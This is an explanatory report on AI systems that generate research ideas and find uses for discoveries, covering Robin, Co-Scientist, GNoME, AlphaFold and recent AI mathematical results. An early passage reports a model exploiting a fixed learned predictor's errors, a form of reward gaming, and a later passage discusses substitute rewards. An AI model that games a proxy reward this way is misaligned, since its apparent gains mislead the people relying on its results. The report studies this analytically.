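| GPT-6 Sol with 300 past results in its prompt | 6.2 | 11.3 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 17.1 | 23.4 | 39.2% |

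The smaller model ended up making better suggestions than GPT-6 Sol, whose predictions had trained it. This is possible because GPT-6 Sol can be better at rating a suggestion than at thinking of one. The best of four suggestions also improved, whereas the best of each batch of 128 in Si and colleagues' experiment did not. The bonus for variety may have helped, but the best of four is a much less demanding measure.

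The trained model's advantage was less consistent than the average suggests. It beat GPT-6 Sol with past results in only 31 of 60 test situations, but its wins were larger than its losses. On a family of models that the researchers had left out of training completely, its average gain was 53.7, compared with 21.6 for GPT-6 Sol with past results.

Lin and colleagues also trained a version without step 5, in which the predictor kept the same 100 results throughout. This predictor ranked two suggestions in the right order 72% of the time at step 16 but only 37% of the time at step 128, which is worse than guessing. With regular updates from real experiments, accuracy at step 128 was still 61%.

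This is over-optimisation again. Suppose 1,000 suggestions are all worthless, and the predictor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The ten it rates highest will have predicted gains of about 2.7 on average, although their real gains are zero. Training then makes suggestions like those ten more common. In one case, a change to a training algorithm had a predicted gain of 0.7 to 1.25 but caused a loss of 1.46. Without updates, this change grew from 30% to 79% of the model's suggestions for that family of networks, but with updates it fell to 8%.

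The average gain depended on which suggestions the researchers tested to update the predictor. It was 17.1 when they tested the highest-rated suggestions and 10.8 when they chose suggestions at random. Random tests can easily miss the errors that training is about to reinforce. The updates explain only part of the improvement, because a predictor given 200 results at the start and never updated still led to an average gain of 14.8.

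### When the experiment is a program

Nearly all of this work concerns machine learning, where a computer can run the whole experiment. The reinforcement learning run that ended with 119 similar ideas took 68 steps, and in each step the small networks trained for up to 25 minutes. If each experiment had taken six months, as a study of animals or crops might, the 68 steps would have taken 34 years, even if all the experiments within each step ran in parallel. Predicted results could reduce the number of real experiments, but a predictor in biology would also need correcting as training went on, and three rounds of corrections at six months each would add a year and a half.

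The goals were also unusually clear. People had already decided that a lower prediction error or a higher benchmark score was better, so the models only had to find ways to improve those measures. Most of this work is applied research by the OECD's definitions, so it is better evidence that an AI can learn to improve a known method than that it can learn to find a new phenomenon or decide which one to look for.

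### Whether skill at verifiable tasks carries over

A discovery system would also face tasks that no experiment can score quickly. Training on proofs, code and fast experiments might still help with these tasks if the skills carry over to them. In November 2026, METR published tests of both work that can be scored quickly and work that can't.

METR's main measure of a model is its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original results, the time horizon of the leading models doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated those results. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

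Two other tests depended more on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both verdicts can be right only if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful. They suggest that models are improving at this kind of work but started a long way behind. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

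Internal data from AI companies also show a gap. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with estimates that extend METR's results using a general benchmark score. The estimated length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time is 33 times what OpenAI measured internally and 41 times what Google did. These ratios are large, but they compare an extrapolation with a measurement. Real tasks can also have vague instructions or depend on unfamiliar code, so poor carry-over from verifiable work may not explain the whole gap.

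Grading attempts only as pass or fail can hide progress. One researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a 2018 experiment in which two programs argue about which handwritten digit an image shows. They take turns revealing pixels to a third program, which has to name the digit after seeing only six. Each model had three attempts, and the researcher counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Some later failures were close. In one, a missing minus sign made the two programs cooperate instead of compete.

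In 2023 the task could easily have seemed impossible to train on, because the early attempts were so poor that an automatic check would have had almost nothing to reward. Some tasks that look ill-defined now may become easier to score as models improve. But this was a single task with a known answer. The researcher knew what to put on the list from the published experiment, and nobody could write such a list for a discovery that has not happened yet.

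None of these tests shows that training on verifiable tasks caused the progress on the other tasks, because newer models differ from older ones in size, data and many kinds of training. A better test would start with two copies of one model, train only one on proofs and code, and have researchers carry out research ideas from both without knowing which copy proposed each one.

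## How an AI system can find uses for a result

To find a practical use for a result, an application system has to work through five steps:

1. Describe the result by what it does.
2. Generate candidate uses, which are situations where that effect might help.
3. Match the candidates against known needs, such as a disease that lacks a good treatment.
4. Rank the matches.
5. Test the best ones.

The first step matters because people usually classify a result by the purpose they first had for it. Doctors in Japan know ripasudil as a glaucoma drug, but it can also be described as a drug that blocks Rho kinase (ROCK), an enzyme that helps cells control their internal skeleton. Blocking ROCK could be useful far beyond glaucoma.

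Uses can go unnoticed for years even when the relevant facts are in print. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug. Scientists understood how it worked by 2010 but took another ten years to discover that the same action also protects hearing. The delay for ketamine was 22 years.

### One drug through the five steps

Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, looks for treatments for diseases, including new uses for existing drugs. In its main test, it proposed ripasudil for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin received only the name of the disease, so it started with the need and then worked through the other steps.

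Robin drew on 151 papers to list ten mechanisms that might contribute to the disease, each with an assay, a laboratory test that measures one effect. A language model compared the options in pairs, and Robin chose to try to improve phagocytosis, the process by which cells behind the retina engulf and clear away debris. A mistake at this step would do the most damage, because if weak phagocytosis accompanies the disease but doesn't cause the blindness, every drug Robin picks could pass the assay and still not help patients.

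Robin then used about 400 papers to generate 30 candidates. One was Y-27632, another chemical that blocks ROCK. Robin had found a single paper in which Y-27632 helped sluggish retinal cells from human donors engulf more. One paper was enough here, but a system that relies on the literature will miss any use for which the literature contains no clue.

For each candidate, an agent called Falcon wrote a report on what the drug does and what its drawbacks might be. Such a report can be too vague to rule anything out, and it can include an effect that appears only at doses too high for any patient to take.

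To rank the candidates, a language model compared the reports in pairs. Thirty candidates make 435 pairs, and Robin used a random 300 of them. It then calculated a strength for each drug with a standard formula:

```
chance that drug i beats drug j  =  strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j)
```

A drug with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. The program finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts, so it can rank two drugs that were never compared directly.

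On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten candidates were also in the experts' top ten, whereas random picks from a list of 30 would match about 3.3. When a comparison was repeated, the judge gave the same answer 88% of the time and the experts 61%. This consistency doesn't show that the judge was accurate, since a judge that always picked the longer report would be perfectly consistent. Robin's judge also took into account the quality of the supporting literature, which puts a promising but little-studied drug at a disadvantage.

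FutureHouse's staff tested five of the top candidates in the first round, according to Ghareeb and colleagues (the organisation's announcement gives the number as ten). One of them, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. Robin suggested measuring gene activity in the treated cells, and the measurements showed a threefold rise in ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. In the second round the staff tested ten more drugs, and ripasudil did best.

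The size of ripasudil's effect is less clear. Finch, Robin's data analysis agent, calculated that ripasudil had increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses found an improvement, but an application system choosing between ripasudil and a drug with a reliable threefold effect would choose differently depending on which number it used. The main difference in method that Ghareeb and colleagues describe is that the human also subtracted background signal, but they call that signal minimal, so it doesn't explain the gap.

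The comparison with Y-27632 was also uneven, because the cells received ripasudil at five times the concentration. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need different doses and longer exposure.

### What people did in the Robin experiment

*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) calls the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". That is a little generous, because people chose the disease, decided how many candidates to test and changed the assay. Robin had suggested testing whether cells would engulf fragments of light-sensitive retinal cells, but the staff used fluorescent beads because those were available. The staff also did all the laboratory work and prepared the raw genetic data, and Finch depended heavily on experts to write its prompts.

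Robin still did work that would normally take specialists a long time. The whole project, including building Robin, took two and a half months. Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are much less capable than the language models of late 2026.

When *Nature* published the work in May 2026, Rodriques and colleagues also reported validation in primary human retinal cells. Robin had also proposed a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily clock. Nobody has given KL001 to a person, so it has no safety record like ripasudil's.

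### Google's Co-Scientist

*Nature* published a paper on Google's Co-Scientist at the same time. A scientist gives this system a research goal, and a supervising agent divides the work among several others. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes their roles. One agent proposes hypotheses, and another groups similar ones so that the search covers a wider range of ideas. A third criticises the hypotheses as a peer reviewer would. A ranking agent then compares them in a tournament of simulated debates. Another agent combines and refines the winners, and a final agent writes up a proposal for the scientist.

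Co-Scientist uses most of its computation to verify claims, mainly by checking them against papers and databases. This can catch a hypothesis that contradicts a known fact, but it can't establish that a drug works.

Co-Scientist suggested new drug candidates and combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), these showed potential benefit in lab-grown cancer cells but still need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing. Co-Scientist also found new drug targets for liver fibrosis and genetic mechanisms behind antimicrobial resistance. Working out a mechanism can be basic research, so Co-Scientist did some of both jobs that the proposal would divide between two systems. As with Robin, scientists set the goal, judged the suggestions and ran the experiments.

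Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes both groups' hypotheses as largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that". Drug matching is a favourable test for such systems because the drugs and diseases are already in databases, and many of the drugs have years of safety data. A new theorem or an unfamiliar physical effect would have no comparable records.

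### Searching from a need or from a result

Robin and Co-Scientist both start with something a person wants. The proposal requires the opposite search, which starts with a drug and looks for diseases it might treat. Starting with the drug is harder, even though both searches look for the same drug-disease pairs.

One reason is the cost of testing. FutureHouse could test all of its candidates with the same assay because they were all meant for the same use. Fifteen possible uses for one drug might need fifteen different assays, perhaps in fifteen laboratories.

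Needs are also harder to list than drugs. Medicine has good catalogues of diseases, but nobody keeps a catalogue of everything that farmers, builders and manufacturers would like to do better. People notice some needs only after a result makes it possible to meet them. For example, customers weren't asking for radio when Maxwell published his equations.

An AI system that starts from a need can stop searching when it finds something that works well enough. If the system starts from a result and finds no use for it, it can't easily tell whether the result has no use yet or the search missed one.

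### Joining two sets of papers

The classic method for finding such matches is literature-based discovery, which the information scientist Don Swanson introduced in 1986. Swanson was interested in what he called "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains this as published knowledge that goes unnoticed because researchers in two fields are unaware of each other.

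Swanson's first example was Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow sharply. One set of papers reported that patients with Raynaud's tend to have thicker blood and platelets that clump more. Another reported that fish oil reduces both. No paper had connected the two, so Swanson did:

```
fish oil  -->  thinner blood, less clumping  -->  relief from Raynaud's disease
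   A                      B                                 C
```

The linking concept, B, makes the search manageable. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) reconstructs the two literatures as they stood in November 1985 and finds 1,273 records on Raynaud's and 153 on fish oil. Checking every record in one set against every record in the other would take 194,769 comparisons, far more than looking for terms that appear in both sets.

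In 1988, researchers at Albany Medical College reported a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 patients. Swanson quoted their conclusion that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold and delay the narrowing of the blood vessels. The full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), describes a double-blind design, in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking fish oil and who olive oil. The trial is much stronger evidence than a chain of abstracts, but it was small. Swanson later had a second success, linking magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven neglected connections.

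Swanson began with a need, in this case a disease. *EpiphaNet* describes how he searched for Raynaud's, noticed a few reports about blood, and then looked for papers that discussed those blood factors but didn't mention Raynaud's. The proposal requires a search that begins with a result. In principle, the same method could do this by starting with fish oil, listing its effects, and looking for diseases in which those effects would help.

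The main problem is the number of connections. If each concept links to 200 others, two steps can lead to as many as 40,000 endpoints. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that most paths through a large network of knowledge are scientifically meaningless, and argues for linking claims and evidence instead of words that appear together. The words "fish oil" and "blood viscosity" would appear together whether the oil thinned the blood or thickened it, but only thinning would help a patient with Raynaud's.

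### Predicting which materials have a useful property

Later methods replace Swanson's single linking concept with a measure of how closely a material is associated with a property across thousands of papers. They usually turn words into vectors, so that terms used in similar contexts are near each other. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, also included the scientists who wrote the papers.

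One model uses a network that links the materials, properties and authors in each paper. A simulated walker starts at a property, such as ferroelectricity (an electric polarisation that can be reversed), and picks a random paper that mentions it. The walker moves to an author or material in that paper, then to another paper with the same author or material, and so on. The model assigns similar vectors to the property and the materials that often appear on these walks, and predicts that the 50 materials with vectors closest to the property's have that property.

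Sourati and Evans built the network from papers published before 2001, then checked the predictions against discoveries through 2018. For three energy-related properties and a pool of 100,000 compounds, the share of correct predictions was on average twice that of a model that used only the text of abstracts. For matching about 4,000 approved drugs to 100 diseases, the share was 43% higher than the text-only model's.

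The biggest gain was for COVID-19. Within a year, 36–38% of the drugs the model chose had entered a clinical trial for the disease, compared with 10% of those from the text-only model. By July 2021 the figures had risen to 42% and 12%. Sourati and Evans describe the model's rate as 350 to 400% higher, but 42% is 3.5 times 12%, which is 250% higher.

These predictions are as much about what scientists will test as about which drugs will work. A COVID-19 prediction counted as correct if someone started a trial of the drug, whether or not it helped, and many drugs that researchers tried against COVID-19 did not. Knowing who works on what improves the model's predictions because people tend to test materials that they or their collaborators have already studied. An application system that used this method might find an expected use sooner, but it would be less likely to find one that nobody was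 already working toward.

Sourati and Evans (2022), in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, scored each material for scientific plausibility and for its distance from the people who study a given property. They varied the weight on distance from −1 (stay close to the experts) to 1 (avoid them), and weights of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best most consistently. Few of the resulting predictions appeared in later papers, but their average quality was comparable to, and sometimes higher than, that of published discoveries. Sourati and Evans estimated quality from physical calculations or databases of protein interactions, not from experiments, so these predictions are only good candidates for testing.

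All of these methods would have trouble with a new result. The drug predictions were more accurate for diseases whose drugs appeared often in the literature (correlation 0.74). A newly discovered material would have no papers or authors to connect it to the network. The application system would have to link the material to uses through its measured effects, much as Swanson linked fish oil to a disease through blood viscosity. The handover would therefore need to describe those effects in detail.

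### Looking for the same function elsewhere

Some of the best uses are in fields that share no vocabulary with the original result. The Argentine car mechanic Jorge Odón saw a trick for getting a loose cork out of an empty bottle with a plastic bag, and realised that a similar device could help deliver a baby. A search for papers about corks would not have found this use.

Analogy search tries to find such connections by separating what something is for from how it works. In *Accelerating Innovation Through Analogy Mining* (2017), Hope, Chan and colleagues asked people to mark the words describing purpose and mechanism in product descriptions from an invention website. They then trained a neural network to represent each product's purpose and mechanism as separate vectors, and used these to find products with a similar purpose but a different mechanism. People shown such products as inspiration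 produced more good ideas than people shown products with similar wording. Related work on patents, such as *Function Based Design-by-Analogy* (Murphy, Fu and colleagues, 2014), compares inventions by the verbs that describe what they do.

These searches also start from a need, because a designer has a purpose and wants a new way to achieve it. An application system would instead keep the mechanism and look for a different purpose, as Odón did. This wouldn't require a new kind of vector, but it could produce many false matches, because an analogy carries over the function and leaves out the conditions. For example, a method for removing a cork from a bottle is acceptable even if it damages the cork, so it may not be safe for delivering a baby.

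### Predicting commercial potential

Another kind of model starts with the result, as the proposal requires, but estimates how likely it is to be commercially useful without identifying a use. In *Measuring the Commercial Potential of Science* (2024), Masclans, Hasan and Cohen used a language model to estimate this likelihood for scientific findings before anyone knew what would become of them. They checked the estimates against how findings progressed through a major university's technology transfer process, which turns research into patents and licences, and against companies' use of academic science.

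Such a score could help an application system decide which of a thousand results to examine first, but not what to do with any of them. The score also has the same weakness as predicted citations, because a model trained on what companies have used in the past will tend to give higher scores to similar results.

### Which way each system searches

| Method or system | Starts from | Returns | Direction |
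|---|---|---|---|
| Swanson's fish oil study | A disease | A food that might help | Need to result |
| Sourati and Evans | A wanted property or a disease | 50 materials or drugs | Need to result |
| Analogy search in products | A purpose | Other mechanisms | Need to result |
| Commercial potential | A scientific finding | A score | From a result, but without finding a use |
| Robin | A disease | Drugs, with an assay | Need to result |
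| Co-Scientist | A research goal | Ranked hypotheses | Need to result in the drug tests |

None of these does the application system's whole job. Several could run in reverse, but good results in one direction don't guarantee good results in the other. Suppose a model gives three drugs these scores for two diseases:

| | Common disease | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Drug Y | 0.75 | 0.20 |
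| Drug Z | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Someone looking for a drug for the rare disease would read down the second column and correctly pick X, but someone looking for a use for X would read across the first row and pick the common disease, for which X is the worst of the three drugs. The common disease has higher scores only because more papers mention it. A developer could correct for this, for example by comparing each score with the average for that disease, but would have to test the corrected method. Drug databases would make that test fairly easy. The developer could give the system only what scientists knew before they discovered later uses for old drugs, and count how many of those uses it found.

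### What counts as a successful use

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checks cost almost nothing, with biomedicine, where tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. Robin's assay was quick for a biomedical test. The cells spent an hour with the drug and three hours with the beads, and then a machine measured how much they had engulfed. Even so, two analyses of the same measurements gave results that differed by a factor of four.

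The assay was also only the first of several tests that ripasudil would need. Doctors already use the drug in the eye to treat glaucoma, which is an advantage for safety, but that treatment acts mainly at the front of the eye. Macular degeneration damages the back, so researchers would have to show that a safe dose reaches the right cells. They would then need to test whether patients keep more of their sight. However quickly an AI suggested the drug, that trial would be slow because the disease develops over years.

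Cost and demand are even harder to test in advance. About 1.5 million people in the United States have a form of the disease that threatens their vision, so the need is clear, but demand also depends on the price, insurance coverage and what other treatments exist by then. A company has to expect enough profit to pay for the trials, and that profit can be hard to make on an old drug if competitors can sell it too. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) that systems like Robin could reshape early drug discovery only if policy supports the necessary data, infrastructure, regulation and incentives. Better ranking by the AI would not provide any of these.

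Suppose a drug that passes the assay has an even chance of meeting each of four further requirements: benefit to patients, safety, acceptable cost and demand. Only one in sixteen such drugs would end up in use. A return signal based on the assay would arrive within days but would be wrong about the other fifteen, while a signal based on actual use would take years.

Developers who trained an application system on the quick signal would be using a substitute reward. With the phagocytosis assay, the system would learn to find chemicals that make cells in a dish swallow fluorescent beads, at whatever concentration worked best. Testing the top candidates in animals would expose some mistakes, but the system would need several rounds of testing to learn from them, and each round could take months.

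## AI discoveries and what became of them

Several AI systems have already made discoveries, but none of them was paired with a system that finds applications, so chemists, biologists and computer scientists had to work out how the results could be used.

### GNoME's crystals

GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicts new crystals. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced 2.2 million of them, including 380,000 stable ones. Batteries, solar panels and computer chips depend on inorganic crystals, and stability matters because a crystal that decomposes is of little use.

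A new crystal is stable if no mixture of other substances with the same atoms has lower energy. Suppose chemists know a compound AB, whose energy is −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom compared with the pure elements A and B. A new crystal, AB₃, must have lower energy per atom than a mixture of AB and leftover B. Half the atoms in that mixture are in AB and half are in pure B, so its average energy is −0.20 eV per atom. AB₃ is therefore stable if its energy is −0.23 eV per atom, but will tend to break up if it is −0.18 eV.

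GNoME's neural network estimated the energies of candidate crystals, many of which came from swapping elements in known ones. A slower physics calculation then checked the promising candidates, and the developers retrained the network on the results. Over several rounds, the share of candidates that passed the check rose from under 10% to over 80%. The search found 2.2 million crystals calculated to be more stable than known compounds. Of these, 380,000 still counted as stable when the new crystals were also compared with one another.

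GNoME resembles the proposal's discovery system because its training score measured stability, not usefulness. Its output was a database of predicted structures, and someone who wanted a better battery still had to find out which crystals conduct lithium. Merchant and Cubuk reported some early searches of this kind that found 528 possible lithium conductors and 52,000 layered compounds similar to graphene, which might be useful in electronics. They also reported that outside laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. This is good evidence that GNoME can predict stability, but those laboratories hadn't needed GNoME to find the crystals.

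The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) looked for compounds in the database that were new, credible and useful. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, they reported "scant evidence" of any that were all three. They also objected to calling the predictions "materials", because the word implies a use. According to The Stack, many of the predicted crystals depend on an orderly arrangement of metal ions that is unlikely in the real world.

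The ordering problem arises because the physics calculation models a crystal at absolute zero, with each metal in its own fixed positions. In a hot furnace, similar metals often swap places at random. For an even mix of two metals at 1,000 kelvin (about 730°C), this disorder lowers the free energy by roughly 0.06 eV per metal atom. If ordering lowers the energy by less than that, the furnace will produce the disordered version, which chemists may already know.

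Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to the hundreds of crystals that other scientists had made. This is a reasonable response to doubts about credibility, but it doesn't show that the crystals are useful. Cheetham and Seshadri still thought the method had promise and wanted developers to involve more experts in making and analysing crystals.

Three years after the announcement, no GNoME crystal appears to be in commercial use. New materials often take a decade or two to reach the market, so it is too early to tell whether any of these crystals will. The size of the database is also a problem, because a laboratory that made and tested one crystal a day would need more than 1,000 years to get through all 380,000. At that rate, it could test the 528 possible lithium conductors in about a year and a half.

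### AlphaFold's protein structures

AlphaFold2's results reached other researchers much more smoothly. Its developers at DeepMind worked with the European Bioinformatics Institute to put more than 200 million predicted protein structures in a free database. Biologists had measured only about 200,000 structures by then, and a single measurement could take months or years. Each prediction comes with confidence scores for its parts, so biologists can see which parts to trust.

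Biologists had wanted these structures for decades and already had uses for them, but some uses were new. The Innovative Genomics Institute describes a study in which researchers searched databases of predicted structures for relatives of Cas13, a protein that bacteria use to cut the RNA of viruses. Over long periods of evolution, a protein's amino acid sequence can change almost completely while its shape stays much the same, so a search by shape can find relatives that a search by sequence would miss.

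The study answered questions about how CRISPR systems evolved and also produced new genome-editing tools. CRISPR is a family of bacterial defence systems, some of which scientists have turned into gene-editing tools. The same people recognised both the basic and the applied results of this one search. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for genome editing, says that in many organisms 40–80% of genes encode proteins of unknown function, so the same approach could be useful far beyond CRISPR.

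Drug designers use a protein's structure to look for small molecules that fit into the protein. For two receptors found in the brain, researchers searched using both AlphaFold2's predicted structures and structures measured in a laboratory, and found working molecules at similar rates. The predictions can therefore save the time needed to measure a structure, at least for some proteins.

Predicting a protein's structure is only one step in developing a drug. The structure doesn't show whether blocking the protein will help a patient, and many proteins change shape as they work. New drugs tend to take ten years or more to reach patients, so it is too early to measure AlphaFold2's effect on the number of approved drugs. Its effect on research is easier to see, but comparing laboratories that use it with those that don't could be misleading, because early adopters may already be more productive.

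### An enzyme system without a known function

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. The agents had noticed an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses, according to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

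The original CRISPR took a long time to become useful. Scientists in Japan noticed its repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but no experiment showed that the sequences help bacteria resist viruses until 2007. The gene-editing method followed in 2012, so it is no sign of failure that the new genes have no known function after a few weeks. Because the genes resemble CRISPR, biologists can start by putting them into bacteria, testing whether the enzymes cut DNA or RNA, and finding out what directs the enzymes to a particular sequence. An application system could suggest these experiments, but it couldn't determine the results from the DNA alone.

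It is also unclear how much of the discovery was new. According to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen objected that the Copenhagen team had already shown its own work to Claude and that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding". Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

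Both accounts could be true, because two groups that search the same public databases can find the same pattern. If they did so independently, the match is mild evidence that the pattern is real. The dispute matters for the proposal because a discovery system that learned from unpublished human work could appear more original than it was. Records of the agents' instructions and what they read would help settle the dispute.

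### A 3-SAT algorithm too slow to run

A 3-SAT problem asks whether some set of true-or-false choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the choices. With n choices there are 2^n combinations to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, said that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with n. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a factor that matters much less, it is:

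```
trying every combination:  2^n

new algorithm:             2^( C × n × log log n / √(log n) )

C is a fixed number, and the logarithms are to base 2
```

The fraction shrinks toward zero as n grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks very slowly. If C were 1, a problem with a million choices would need about 2^967,000 steps instead of 2^1,000,000. Even 2^100 steps would take about 40,000 years on a computer that performed a billion billion steps per second.

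The algorithm is even less practical than this formula suggests. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how big a problem has to be before the algorithm does more than try every combination. The faster of the paper's two versions needs at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (choices and conditions). The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store such a problem.

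Companies already check computer chips and software by solving 3-SAT and related problems, mostly with programs that use conflict-driven clause learning. This method makes one choice at a time and works out its consequences. When the choices lead to a contradiction, the method records which ones caused it so that it never repeats that combination. It can still take exponential time on the worst problems, but real problems often have structure that it can exploit. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this method in practice.

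Other theorists were the first to use the result. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had written simpler proofs, and Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed that the result also gives a faster way to simulate a certain type of theoretical computer. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study the proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. The website hosting the paper labels it as mostly AI-generated text and lists the level of human understanding as "some parts".

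The refutation may eventually have an indirect use, because many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis implied that no algorithm for finding k people in a network who all know each other could be much faster than checking every group of k people. Researchers now have a reason to look again for faster methods, but the refutation doesn't show them how to find any.

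### A new algorithm for linear programming

Linear programming finds the best way to use limited resources when costs and limits add up in simple proportion. A refinery might use it to decide how much of each fuel to make from its crude oil. In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for this problem, which experts had sought for decades. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that older methods with a guaranteed speed could need more arithmetic steps when the problem's numbers had more digits. The number of steps in a strongly polynomial algorithm depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

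Most users would hardly notice the difference, because ordinary software stores each number in a fixed 64 bits, so the number of digits doesn't grow, and existing methods already solve very large problems. One possible exception is scheduling a project to maximise its value in today's money. Researchers can rewrite this as a linear programme, but the discounting can produce numbers with an enormous number of digits. Nobody appears to have reported a practical use of the new algorithm by early December, less than two weeks after its release. Testing a possible use should be fairly easy if someone can write a workable program, because standard collections of problems already exist.

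At the same time, OpenAI released a related disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the claim that a fairly short path along the edges of a many-sided shape always joins any two corners. The simplex method, one of the standard ways to solve linear programmes, moves along these edges from corner to corner. Kalai led an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the conjecture (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*). Huiberts thinks the disproof has limited practical relevance, because the smallest counterexample has about 10^(10^19) dimensions and real software doesn't follow the edges exactly.

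Even so, Huiberts found something useful in the disproof. Real programs often make small changes to a problem's limits, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that the simplex method runs in polynomial time with these changes. The disproof rules out that guarantee for the traditional version, so the changes now provably speed up the method. This explains an existing practice but doesn't give users a faster program.

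An AI system has also made practical progress in optimisation without a new general theorem. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) gave an AI agent ten problems from a public collection that commercial software had failed to solve in nine years of work. Rybin reports that the agent outperformed all human-designed software on these and several other kinds of problem, running for 30 minutes on average. It designed a method for each problem and sometimes used ordinary linear programming software for part of the work. The agent could not have relied on OpenAI's new algorithm, which came out the day after Rybin's note.

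The test was imperfect because the agent could search the internet and a few of the best solutions were already in the literature. The agent also over-optimised when asked to minimise a neural network's training error. The network got every training example right but scored only 70% on new ones, compared with 85% for an ordinary baseline.

Fortnow asks what, apart from breaking codes, a fast algorithm for all such hard problems would let anyone do that they can't already do by other means. If the answer is "not much", even an application system that searches very well could find no practical use for some of the most celebrated results in computer science.

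### How scientists divide work among AI systems

Scientists already use different AI systems for different jobs. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) drew on about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and a survey of over 600 scientists. They found that scientists used language models for general analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models to make predictions, generate data and classify things within one field. The two sets of tasks overlapped little.

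Codreanu and colleagues call language models and specialised models complements, in the economic sense that having one makes the other more valuable. For example, a biologist might ask a language model to write the code that runs AlphaFold2 on a thousand proteins. A division of tasks between the two is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. A stronger test would be whether scientists use specialised models more after they gain access to a better language model.

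This division also differs from the one in the proposal because it separates general tools from specialised ones, and a scientist can use either kind for basic or applied research. Anthropic describes a similar mixture in biology, where some laboratories use Biomni, a general system that combines hundreds of tools, while others build systems for one bottleneck. Iain Cheeseman's laboratory at the Whitehead Institute and MIT switches off thousands of genes in tens of millions of human cells and photographs the results. Laboratories like this could produce far more data than they had time to analyse, so Cheeseman's group uses AI to help interpret its data.

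Many scientists still connect these steps themselves. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that, of 1,260 social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026, 81% had tried a chatbot in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents, which can write and run an analysis on their own. Use has probably grown since, but at the time most of these researchers were far from handing results from one AI system to another without a person in between.

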